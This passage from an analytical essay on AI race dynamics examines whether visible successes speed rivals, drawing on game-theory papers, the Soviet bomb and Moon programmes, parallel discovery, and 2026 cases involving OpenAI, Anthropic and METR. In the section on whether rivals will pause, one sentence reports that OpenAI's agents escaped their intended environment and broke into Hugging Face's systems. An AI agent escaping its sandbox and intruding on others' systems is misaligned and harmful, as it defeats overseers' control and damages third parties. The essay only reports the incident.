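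The second version seems closer to AI, where a slightly better model rarely eliminates its competitors. But Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a race becomes more dangerous if the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too, and coming second does not make an AI system harmless.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms facing a danger so high that each would stop if it were sure the other would. They find that each firm prefers to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. With faster detection, a firm loses less by waiting for that confirmation. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can therefore at first eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop early, and only very fast detection restores it.

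*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a simulation to estimate how much of the speed comes from rivalry. Three companies go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, they take 18 months, with an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that serves their joint interest, they take 69 months, and the chance is about 4%. Removing the contest for first place, before changing anything else, closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between the two cases. That share falls to 69% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

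However, Gan did not measure the contest's strength. He took the racing speed from a scenario and set the strength so that the companies would choose that speed. This attributes to the contest any part of the speed that his other forces could not explain. His more useful result may be that if one company slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow too, but only part of the way.

### An experiment on falling behind

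In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race like this. They recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology, and could see each other's past choices and progress.

In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more, whatever the opponent did. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them. But a winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. This risk reached its maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, only if the player had chosen Unsafe every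 time.

The researchers preregistered two main predictions, and both failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and players' general appetite for risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices. The result in the title comes from a later exploratory analysis.

The clearest pattern in that analysis was imitation. Among players who had just chosen Safe, an opponent's Unsafe move raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 83% (coefficient 0.607, *p* = 0.002). A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65% of the time.

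The effect of falling behind was smaller and much less certain. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34% (*p* = 0.048), which would move a player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 57%. The effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out players' first-round choices. It also reversed after rounds in which a player had chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, with players slightly less likely to choose Unsafe again the further behind they were.

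The rules may also have produced some of the effect. Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could collect the extra 1.4 points without risk. A real company that falls behind and cuts corners can still have an accident. Fernández Domingos and Han note other limits. The race was short, the risk fell only on the player who took it, and the associations don't show that one move caused the next.

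The experiment is even less informative about discouragement, because players couldn't quit and would have saved nothing by quitting. It suggests that people who must keep racing copy an opponent's recklessness, but it can't show how many would have quit if they had been able to.

### The Soviet Moon programme

The Soviet Union gave up on landing a crew on the Moon. Kennedy had announced the American goal in May 1961, but the Soviet government did not order a crewed landing until August 1964. Korolev was to build the N1, a rocket about the size of the American Saturn V. He had fallen out with Valentin Glushko, the country's leading designer of rocket engines, over which fuel to use. He turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, who built aircraft engines and could offer only fairly small rocket engines, so the N1's first stage needed 30. Korolev died in January 1966, and his deputy, Vasily Mishin, took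 over.

Money was short, and rival design bureaus competed for it. To save money and time, the project never built a stand for firing the whole first stage on the ground, so engineers could test all 30 engines together only by launching the rocket.

The N1, the Soviet moon rocket, failed on its first flight in February 1969. On 3 July the second one fell back and wrecked its launch pad, less than three weeks before Apollo 11 landed. These failures can't have been a reaction to the American landing, and after them the Soviet Union had no chance of landing people on the Moon first.

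After the American landing in the summer of 1969, the Soviet leaders paid for a new launch pad and two more flights, in June 1971 and November 1972. The simplest model predicts that the landing itself would have discouraged them enough to stop that summer. Both flights failed, although the last rocket flew until shortly before its first stage was due to separate. Mishin's engineers were also planning an expedition with longer stays on the surface than the Americans had managed, which might still have given a second landing some value.

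In May 1974 the leadership replaced Mishin with Glushko, who halted the N1 at once. Two more rockets with improved engines were nearly ready, and the engineers had hoped to launch one within months. Formal cancellation followed in 1976. Four failures in four flights were reason enough to doubt the rocket, and Glushko had his own reasons to dislike it. But a government that still hoped to be first would probably have paid for a fifth attempt with a rocket so close to completion. After Apollo, the Soviets had much less to gain from a Moon landing, so each further failure was harder to accept.

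The discouragement is easier to see in a separate Soviet project to fly cosmonauts around the Moon without landing. It used a smaller rocket and was close to success. In September 1968 an uncrewed craft, Zond 5, carried two tortoises around the Moon and back alive. That December, Apollo 8 took three astronauts into orbit around the Moon. The Soviet craft still had dangerous faults, since Zond 6 had lost its cabin air and crashed in November. But Zond 7 made the trip successfully in August 1969, and even then no cosmonauts followed. Most of the money had already been spent, so the best explanation is that a second-place flight around the Moon was worth almost nothing.

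Quitting was also easy because the Soviet Union had kept its plans secret, so officials could maintain for two decades that they had never been racing to the Moon. A display that discourages a rival in one race can also push it into another. The Soviet Union could move money and engineers to space stations, and it launched the first one, Salyut 1, in April 1971, two years before the American Skylab. After Gagarin's flight, Kennedy had chosen a contest in which the Soviet head start would matter little, and Soviet leaders did much the same after Apollo.

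### What decides the response

The same four conditions run through the models and the cases.

| Condition | The rival tends to speed up when | The rival tends to give up when |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gap | It is close, or could still overtake | The leader is far ahead and hard to pass |
| Value of second place | A latecomer gets most of the benefit, as with the bomb | Only the first gets much, as with the Moon |
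| Cost of catching up | It can afford the remaining work | The remaining work is expensive and keeps failing |
| Fear of the leader | It thinks it would be in danger without the technology | It can live with the leader's success |

These conditions don't matter equally. A large gap discourages a rival mainly when second place is worth little. Enough fear can outweigh both the gap and the cost, as it did for Stalin in 1945. A rival may abandon a project whose only purpose was to be first, even if the gap is small. A rival that stays in the race speeds up only if it adds money, people or machines to the project.

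A leader can discourage its rivals by showing a lead so large that they are unlikely to win. But announcing that it will use the lead to dominate them makes giving up worse for them, and for a government that could easily cancel the discouragement. For companies selling AI, the value of second place probably matters more. As long as the second- or third-best model can still attract paying customers, a competitor's better model is a reason to hurry, at least for companies that can still afford the next round of chips and data centres.

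## Whether the rivals would have arrived anyway

Some rivals are already nearly finished when a leader succeeds, and they arrive soon afterwards on their own schedule. This *parallel arrival* is the main empirical objection to the argument that displaying a success shortens the leader's lead. If DeepSeek would have released R1 in January 2025 whatever OpenAI did, OpenAI lost none of its lead by showing o1.

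### Discoveries that several people make

For a century, sociologists have studied cases in which people independently make the same scientific discovery. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such discoveries and inventions. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), Robert Merton reported on 264 cases that he and Elinor Barber had examined. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and the rest had between four and nine. The discoveries came within a year of each other in about a fifth of the cases and at least ten years apart in about a third.

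Merton thought that multiple discovery was the normal case. People in the same field read the same earlier work and use the same instruments, so many of them become able to solve a problem at about the same time, without needing to hear of another's success. A discovery may be credited to only one person because the others working on it stopped when they read that somebody had finished. As further evidence, Merton pointed out that scientists hurry into print, and used to leave sealed, dated notes with scientific academies, because they expect somebody else to make the same discovery.

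Luck alone produces a similar pattern, as the historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples. On average, 368 apples attract nobody, 368 attract one person, 184 attract two and 61 attract three. The last two figures are close to Merton's 179 and 51. Price chose 1,000 to fit, so only the proportions count as evidence. His model also predicts about four discoveries with five or more discoverers, whereas Merton had 17. But it shows how common coincidence can be without any contact, since about 42% of the apples that anybody reaches for attract more than one person.

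The economist Don Patinkin objected in 1983 that many supposed multiples are not the same discovery, because the central message of one scientist's work was a passing remark in another's. His objection is fair for some historical lists, but it applies less to the AI companies' results of 2026, because both companies set out to settle the same question.

### What a short gap can rule out

In the formula for the lead, a rival with *W* months of work left arrives after a gap of *G* = (1 − *s*)*W*/*k*. The time that the display saved is therefore

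*W* − *G* = *G* × (*k*/(1 − *s*) − 1).

We can't work out the saving from the gap alone, because we rarely know *s* or *k*. A four-month gap is consistent with a large saving or none.

A short gap between the leader's display and a rival's success limits how much time the display can have saved, provided there is a limit on how much it can help. If a rival can skip at most a quarter of its remaining work and at most double its pace, the saving is at most 1.67 times the gap. A gap of four months allows a saving of nearly seven months, and a gap of four hours allows less than seven hours.

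This limit disappears if the rival can copy the method, because *s* is then close to 1. Somebody with a finished proof in front of them can write out their own version in a day, even if they would never have found it alone. So a very short gap is a sign of parallel arrival only if copying has been ruled out.

### Two disproofs on one day

AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both announced on 26 October 2026 that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the puzzle of deciding whether some setting of on-off switches meets every condition in a list, where each condition involves three switches. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every method of solving it with *n* switches takes at least 2^(*cn*) time, for some fixed *c* above zero. The models found a method whose exponent grows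 more slowly than *n*, so it beats any such limit on large enough puzzles.

OpenAI announced first, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, and Anthropic followed within hours. But Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that both companies' models had found their methods on 16 October, ten days before either company announced anything. If those dates are right, neither announcement can have helped the other company make the discovery.

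OpenAI waited ten days because its first version of the proof was "completely unreadable" and a team spent that time rewriting it. Anthropic may have published when it did because of OpenAI's announcement, or the companies may have agreed on a day. Neither possibility affects when the models found the result.

Fortnow also mentions two academics, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, who had posted simpler proofs by 28 October, within two days of the announcement. They were simplifying a published argument, so their work depended completely on the announcement. Anthropic arrived within hours but apparently didn't depend on it at all, so the length of the gap would have been a very poor guide to who had learned from OpenAI.

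It is still striking that two companies found the same result on the same day. A rumour might explain this, like the false one that started OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes. The two papers also give the same running time, apart from constant factors, which could mean that an idea passed from one company to the other or that both models took the same natural approach to its limit.

Luck is a better explanation than it first appears. If two companies each solve a problem on a random day in the same 90-day period, they have a one in 90 chance of solving it on the same day. A hundred such problems would produce about one such coincidence on average, and people will write about that one and ignore the other 99.

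The companies were attempting problems in large numbers. According to *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026), by 6 October OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems, which were under 10% of the problems it had given to its AI. It must therefore have tried more than 3,700. A company working through thousands of well-known problems hardly needs a rival's success to choose which one to try. Rivals are therefore much more likely to reach the same result independently than they were in September, when OpenAI started on the Millennium problems because of a rumour.

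### Two proofs in an evening

Four weeks later the companies published in the opposite order. At 5:43 a.m. Beijing time on 24 November (still 23 November in the United States), Anthropic put a proof that VP ≠ VNP on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI's proof followed 3 hours and 47 minutes later, according to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

The problem, which Leslie Valiant posed in 1979, compares two sums computed from a square table of numbers, the *determinant* and the *permanent*. Both use every possible way of choosing one entry from each row and column, and multiply the chosen entries together. The permanent adds all of these products, while the determinant subtracts some of them. Computers can find the determinant quickly, but VP ≠ VNP means that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than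 any fixed power of the table's width, *n*.

Both proofs establish this. Anthropic's shows that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as 2 raised to a multiple of (log *n*)^(4/3), while OpenAI's gives a weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. OpenAI's also covers methods that approximate the permanent to any desired accuracy, although its computer-checked version covers only exact methods. Anthropic's paper has 70 pages and 73,000 lines of Lean code, and OpenAI's has 30 pages and 440,000 lines.

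The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought, on a first reading, that the techniques looked similar. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), he describes both as a difficult compression step followed by *diagonalization*, which means building something that is sure to differ from every item on a list. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives more detail about Anthropic's proof, which divides the problem into two cases and uses diagonalization for only one. In the newspaper report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, 张佳欣 (2026) also writes that the proofs share some ideas but differ at important steps.

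OpenAI almost certainly didn't produce its proof by reading Anthropic's. To do so, it would have had to write almost 2,000 lines of Lean a minute after working out a different argument. OpenAI's model had needed 17 hours just to translate the Navier–Stokes proof. If OpenAI had been copying, it would also have had little reason to publish a weaker bound than Anthropic's.

The shared ideas can also be explained without a leak. Aaronson calls diagonalization "the oldest trick in the book", and Anthropic's paper cites more than 100 earlier works. These include a manuscript by OpenAI, so Anthropic's model could draw on at least some of its competitor's published research. It is unclear how much that manuscript contributed.

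### Discovering sooner and publishing sooner

OpenAI wrote in its update log that it had obtained the result on 6 November, although it gave no evidence and left the question of priority to mathematicians. If that date is right, OpenAI held the proof for 17 days and then published it within four hours after Anthropic published its own. Anthropic's release would then have sped up OpenAI's publication but not its discovery. Anthropic hasn't said when its own model found the proof, so OpenAI may have found it first.

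Charles Darwin is the best-known example. He had written a long essay on natural selection by 1844 and was still working on a large book about it in June 1858, when Alfred Russel Wallace sent him a paper proposing much the same theory. Friends arranged for the Linnean Society to hear both men's work two weeks later, and Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* the next year. Wallace's paper probably made Darwin publish years sooner, but Darwin had made the discovery long before.

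When we have only publication dates to measure a lead, a rival that releases finished work early will look as if it has caught up quickly. Google's chatbot is a partial example, since much of what Google released after ChatGPT already existed.

Publishing sooner doesn't mean that a rival became capable sooner, but it can still have effects. A released product earns money and attracts users, and a published proof gives others something to build on. A company that had been delaying publication for a clearer explanation or a longer safety check also loses that time.

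### Two teams with one model

Sharing a tool can also lead rivals to the same result at about the same time. In July 2026, Scientific American reported that separate teams had used the same AI model to solve the same problem in quantum cryptography. It concerned *unclonable encryption*, which aims to make an encrypted message impossible to copy. UCSB Computer Science's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* reports that the teams learned of each other through Yao-Ting Lin, a doctoral student who received a draft of one proof on the same afternoon that he heard about the other in a meeting. He put the two groups in touch, and they discussed combining their papers.

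The two successes had a common cause, though neither team had inspired the other. Lin's supervisor, Prabhanjan Ananth, said that when somebody mentions an open problem now, "the first thing is to see if GPT solves it". If everyone does this when a better model comes out, many people will get the same answer within days. In that case, the visible success that matters is the release of the model, which also gives everyone the means of solving the problem.

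OpenAI and Anthropic used different models, but their researchers read the same papers, buy similar chips and test their systems on the same famous problems, so Merton's explanation fits them well. It fits less well for a country that lacks the chips or the staff, because that country may still be unable to solve a problem that has become solvable in San Francisco.

### How long rivals usually take

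Outside mathematics, several researchers have measured how long after the leader its rivals arrived. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists when different countries reached strategic technologies such as atomic bombs, satellites and human spaceflight. In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry* (2001), the economists Rajshree Agarwal and Michael Gort measure the time between the first sale of each of 46 new products and the start of sustained entry by competitors.

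For AI, Ben Cottier's *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (2022) traced how other organisations came to build models like GPT-3, which OpenAI had described in a paper in May 2020. DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, had a comparable model called Gopher by December 2020 but published nothing about it for another year. Epoch AI has since estimated how far the best models are ahead of Chinese models and of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The estimates in the table date from October 2025 and January 2026.

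| Comparison | Measured gap | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: first and second country to reach a strategic technology | From under a month to about 5 years | Long leads were rare among superpowers | How long the second country would have taken without seeing the first |
| Agarwal and Gort: first sale to sustained competition, 1887–1986 | Fell from almost 33 years to 3.4 | Competitors became much faster at entering markets | Whether they reacted more strongly or simply found entry easier |
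| Cottier's subject: GPT-3 to comparable models | 7 months to Gopher's completion, 18 to its publication, about 23 to Meta's downloadable OPT-175B | The gap depends on which event counts as arrival | Whether GPT-3 caused any particular project |
| Epoch AI: open-weight models behind the best model | About 3 months on average | Freely available models followed closely | How much they owed to copying |
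| Epoch AI: Chinese models behind American ones since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | China neither caught up nor dropped out | How far behind China would be if American models had stayed secret |

Bostrom's gaps between first and second arrivals depend heavily on how each achievement is defined. Shepard reached space 23 days after Gagarin, but no American orbited the Earth until John Glenn did so ten months after Gagarin. The Soviet Union tested a kind of hydrogen bomb nine months after the American Mike test, but took three years to test one based on an idea similar to Mike's. A list of second arrivals also leaves out races that rivals abandoned. The Moon landing is the clearest case of a rival being discouraged, and it has no gap to measure because no second country has landed people there.

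Agarwal and Gort's figures suggest that displays don't explain most of a rival's speed. A product in a shop window was as visible in 1900 as in 1980, but competitors in 1900 took about ten times as long to follow it. By 1980, competitors had become much better at using what they saw. Agarwal and Gort mainly credit the easier movement of knowledge and skilled workers between firms, along with larger markets. A display can still prompt a competitor to start, but how long it then takes depends on other factors.

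Cottier similarly found that the cost of computing and a shortage of skilled people held back many organisations that might have wanted their own GPT-3. They all knew such a model was possible as soon as OpenAI published its paper, but most still couldn't build one.

A follower working alone with fewer chips should fall steadily further behind, but Chinese companies have stayed within about 14 months of the leaders since 2023, so something has helped them keep pace. This is only a weak hint about the cause, because the help might have come from seeing American successes, but it might equally have come from published research, distillation, or the talent of their own engineers. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing what the companies were doing before each American release.

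### "The Chinese won't pause"

Many American officials assume that China would race whatever the United States did. In September 2026, after several AI researchers called for the race to slow down, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected the idea: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* also quotes him as saying that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters".

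There are good reasons to believe the first part. Chinese companies want the profits from AI and their government wants the power, and neither motive depends on the latest American model. A rival with such strong motives may already be spending as much as it usefully can, in which case seeing an American success would not make it spend more. An American pause meant only to avoid alarming China would then achieve nothing.

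But a rival that was never going to stop can still speed up. Suppose it has 24 months of work left and will finish whether or not the leader displays anything. If a display makes it work 25% faster, it finishes in just over 19 months. Bessent would be right that the rival would have raced anyway, but the leader would still have lost almost five months of its lead.

The Soviet Union was already working on a bomb before Hiroshima and would have built one anyway. But the American success may have sped up the project by years, and asking only whether the Soviet Union would have built a bomb misses that difference.

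Bessent's words also suggest that a country's pace responds to its rival's success. If a Chinese lead would matter more than anything else, the United States would presumably react to one by trying much harder. He would have to explain why Chinese leaders wouldn't feel the same about an American lead. One possible answer is that they do, and have already made whatever extra effort they can. Evidence about Chinese budgets and factories could show that answer to be wrong.

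AI companies can also change their pace. According to Axios, OpenAI paused parts of its work on its most advanced models after its agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was responding to an accident, not a competitor, but the pause shows that a company can choose to slow down for a while during a race.

People who say that rivals race regardless often fail to distinguish the prediction that China wouldn't slow down if the United States did from the prediction that China wouldn't speed up if the United States visibly succeeded. The first could easily be true and the second false, for example if Chinese leaders distrust an American pause but take an American breakthrough very seriously. Only the second is relevant to whether showing success shortens the leader's lead.

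### Evidence that would separate the two

The most useful evidence is the date of a rival's decisions. If the rival ordered its machines, hired its staff or began training its model before the display, the display can't have caused those decisions. Microsoft, for example, was in talks to invest more in OpenAI before ChatGPT appeared. The case for an effect is much stronger if the rival's plans changed sharply just after the display, as the Soviet project's did in August 1945.

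Anthropic had wanted to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, for some time before OpenAI released its hundreds of manuscripts on 6 October. In August, the website that carried 张佳欣's report had run a headline about a failed attempt by Anthropic. 新智元 reports that Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude worked on their proof from 6 October to 16 November. Taken alone, the shared date suggests that the project was a reaction to OpenAI's release, but the release can at most have affected when Anthropic tried again.

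Internal records would help establish motives, especially if people wrote them before anyone had a reputation to defend. Korolev's satellite proposal of 1955 began with American press reports, so historians can see what he thought would persuade his government. Company memos might offer similar evidence, but outsiders usually see only the ones that leak, and the most dramatic are probably the most likely to leak. A manager who wants more money for a project also has a reason to mention a competitor, even if the project would have gone ahead anyway.

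Budgets are harder to fake, so they can help show whether a leader's success changed a rival's plans. A rival that had committed all its money and chips before that success became visible had little room to speed up. If it then spent far more than planned, someone at the company must have changed their mind. However, a fixed budget doesn't prove that nothing changed, because a company can move people and machines between projects, as Google did after ChatGPT.

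A company that wants to keep a result secret could still prove that it had the result by a certain date. Merton's scientists used sealed notes for this. The modern equivalent is to publish a *hash*, a short string of characters computed from a file. Nobody can work out the file from the string, but anyone who later receives the file can check that it matches. If OpenAI had posted a hash of its VP ≠ VNP proof on 6 November, its claim to have had the proof by then would be easy to check.

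Even complete records might not show whether a rival would have arrived anyway, because a project that began before the leader's latest success may have been prompted by an earlier one. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis ten days before either company announced it, so the announcements could not have influenced either result. But by then Anthropic had seen OpenAI solve Navier–Stokes in September and hundreds of other problems on 6 October. If those results persuaded Anthropic to put more computing into mathematics, they helped speed it up. Checking this would require knowing what Anthropic had planned, before September, to spend on mathematics.

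## Whether keeping quiet protects a lead

If OpenAI had kept its proofs to itself, Anthropic could not have reacted to them. By the formula for the lead, the leader in the earlier example keeps a 30-month lead instead of 24 months if it hides its success for a year. This assumes the rival notices nothing during that year, but a rival can sometimes learn from the silence itself.

### Flerov's letter

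In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms occasionally split without any outside trigger. They reported it in a short note in the American journal *Physical Review*. In early 1942 Flerov, by then a lieutenant in the Soviet air force, was stationed at Voronezh, where he searched foreign journals in the university library for replies. He found none. He also found almost nothing on fission by the physicists who had been writing about it constantly in 1939. Flerov concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb in secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to build one without delay.

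He was right about the secrecy. Since 1940 a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit had been asking American journals to hold back papers on fission, mainly to keep the results from Germany.

The missing papers were good but not conclusive evidence of a secret project, because the war had also drawn many physicists into work on radar. Suppose Flerov had thought such a project 20% likely before he went to the library. The leading physicists had perhaps a 90% chance of disappearing from the journals if there was a project, and perhaps a 15% chance if there wasn't. He should then have raised his estimate to 60%.

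Even if Flerov had been certain, he would have known only that the Americans were trying to build a bomb. He couldn't tell from the lack of fission papers in journals whether they would succeed. It is also hard to attribute Stalin's directive of September 1942 to his letter, since the government had British intelligence on the bomb by then, and the Soviet programme stayed small until Hiroshima. American secrecy failed to hide the project, but for more than three years it hid the proof that a bomb would work, and the Soviet Union did not fund a crash programme without that proof. The story is at least as good an argument for secrecy as against it, although it is usually told as a warning against secrecy.

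Flerov could notice the gap in fission papers only because physicists had been publishing openly before it. Wiener's trick of mixing meaningless messages with real ones might have helped, since a steady supply of dull fission papers would have made the gap less noticeable.

Secrecy that begins before anyone publishes leaves no gap in the published research for rivals to notice. In 1970 James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out that two people could exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. GCHQ kept both results secret until 1997, and no outsider seems to have suspected anything. But its lead lasted only about six years for the idea and four for the method, because others found the same things independently. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in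 1976, and three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a method much like Cocks's the next year.

### Claude in 2022

Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided not to release it. The company explained why in its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*. It said it generally did not publish its work on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up AI progress, and it tried to be careful about demonstrating new capabilities even when it did not publish how they worked. It had therefore used Claude for safety research first, and was now starting to offer it to customers because the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

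This was an attempt to avoid accelerating the field, and not to protect a lead. Anthropic waited until most of its lead had gone.

At most, the delay held back the rush of rival chatbots until 30 November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. If Anthropic could have started selling Claude that summer, the delay postponed the rush by no more than three to six months. The effect was smaller if Claude would have attracted less attention than ChatGPT did, as it probably would have if Anthropic had sold it mainly to businesses. Anthropic also gave up the chance to have the first popular chatbot. By the time it released Claude, on the same day as GPT-4, OpenAI had more users than Anthropic could hope to attract quickly.

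The formula for the lead assumes a single leader who decides when the rival finds out. In 2022 several companies had chatbots, and any of them could end the secrecy by launching one. If three other companies each have a 10% chance of launching in any given month, the chance that all three hold off for six months is only about 15%, and on average the first launch comes in the fourth month. Under these conditions, a company that keeps quiet bears the full commercial cost of its silence but benefits only until the first competitor launches.

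### A warning about Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, but it restricted access to the model. It also started Project Glasswing, which helped defenders repair the affected systems before attackers could find the same flaws. Ding uses the episode to introduce a model of safety warnings and briefly describes what followed.

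Anthropic withheld the details of unrepaired flaws but published summaries of the model's benchmark scores, so competitors didn't have to guess from the warning how good the model was. Restricting access made it harder for rivals to distill the model and kept it away from most attackers, but it didn't hide that such a model was possible.

In an interview, OpenAI's Sam Altman called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing". Soon after the announcement, OpenAI expanded its own programme for giving trusted users access to its models for cybersecurity work.

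OpenAI might have already planned the expansion, even though it looks like a reaction. The programme had been running since February, two months before Anthropic said anything. Giving more defenders access to an existing model also wouldn't shorten Anthropic's lead, whereas speeding up research on the next one would. Ding concludes that the public record can't establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. Finding out would require comparing what OpenAI did with the computing and release plans it had made before 7 April. Altman's remark doesn't help much either, because a competitor would probably play down the announcement whether or not it was worried.

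### The evidence missing from METR's report

Seven months later Anthropic withheld information for a reason that closely matches the argument about displays. It had given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to internal data so that METR could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company told METR that the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

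METR could still publish its main conclusions. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It also estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that the use of AI in research explained most of the increase.

Those conclusions give rivals the proof of feasibility. A company that had doubted whether AI could greatly speed up AI research now has an independent estimate from inside a leading competitor. The cuts can protect only the method, and how much that helps Anthropic keep its lead depends on what it removed. If the missing pages would let a rival double its own pace, publishing them would cut a 12-month lead to six. If they contain mostly internal measurements of the speed-up, a rival could do little with them. An outsider can't tell which is closer to the truth, and Anthropic has a commercial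 reason to cut too much.

The agreement between the two organisations prevented Anthropic from making cuts secretly, because METR had the right to say that there were cuts and whether its findings depended on them. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. But it warned that some of the cuts were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide, and that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to trust METR's choice between them.

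A committee of the British Parliament objected, and its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic on 27 November for the full report. Pip White (2026), who runs the company's business in the United Kingdom and Ireland, replied on 4 December. She broadly agreed with METR's findings and called them serious, but refused the request because the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," she wrote.

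Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that this was no reason to withhold it from a committee that would read it in confidence. He gave Anthropic until 11 December to send a copy, and added that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition with each other ahead of public safety.

Byrne's distinction is a good one. The argument about displays is a reason to keep information from rivals, and a parliamentary committee is not a rival. More readers still mean more chances of a leak, but that is a much better reason to limit the number of copies or let members read the report in a locked room than to show them nothing.

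METR's other report of 5 November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), gives some idea of how much confidential access helps a reviewer. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August risk report and a good deal of other unpublished data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research. A reader with only the public version would have been poorly placed to challenge Anthropic on that.

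### What a bare announcement tells others

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI made the most careful attempt so far to give a warning without revealing the method. They said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not disclose which algorithms were affected, how they found the weaknesses or exactly when. They also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

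A careful reader can still work out a fair amount about the weaknesses. The companies wrote that they are in the underlying mathematics, so searching for programming mistakes would be a waste of time. They said that the weaknesses don't affect the American government's new post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, and that the findings had nothing to do with Anthropic's recent papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several of those standards. Their remedy was a faster move to the new standards, which mainly replace the older public-key systems that computers use to agree on secret keys and to sign messages. Most of these older systems depend on the difficulty of factoring large numbers or of a related problem called the discrete logarithm, so anyone looking for the weaknesses would presumably start there.

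Rivals can also learn from the word "separately". In the earlier example with two laboratories, one quick success raised the probability that the task was easy from 1/2 to 5/6. A second, independent success in the same year would raise it to 25/26, and the expected wait for a third laboratory would fall from 3 years and 4 months to about 2 years and 4 months. The companies said only that they made the discoveries "in recent months". Leaving out the exact dates was sensible, because a rival that knew how long the work had taken could judge its difficulty much better.

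A third laboratory still needs a good enough model, and neither company has released the models that made the discoveries. But a laboratory with a comparable model can now set thousands of copies to work on a short list of problems, much as OpenAI did after the Navier–Stokes rumour, except that this time the news is true.

Complete silence was hardly possible, because millions of organisations have to replace their cryptography and need a reason to do it sooner. The companies were moving their own systems by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later, and the National Security Agency had called for a faster transition on 2 December. If they had all hurried without explaining why, someone like Flerov would have noticed. Anthropic and OpenAI also pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. If others are likely to find the weaknesses anyway, the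 announcement gives attackers less of an advantage, and defenders gain more from starting early.

### Ding's model of warnings

Ding formally analyses the case of a laboratory that finds evidence that its model is dangerous. If the laboratory publicly warns the people who would have to defend against the danger, a rival hears the warning too. Ding assumes that the warning proves only that the danger is real, without giving technical details or benchmark scores. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so the rival also learns something about how far the laboratory has got.

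The rival then either keeps to its planned pace or speeds up. Proof of the danger makes rushing less attractive, because an accident would hurt both companies, but a sign that the laboratory is advanced has the opposite effect, because the rival has more catching up to do and still has time to do it.

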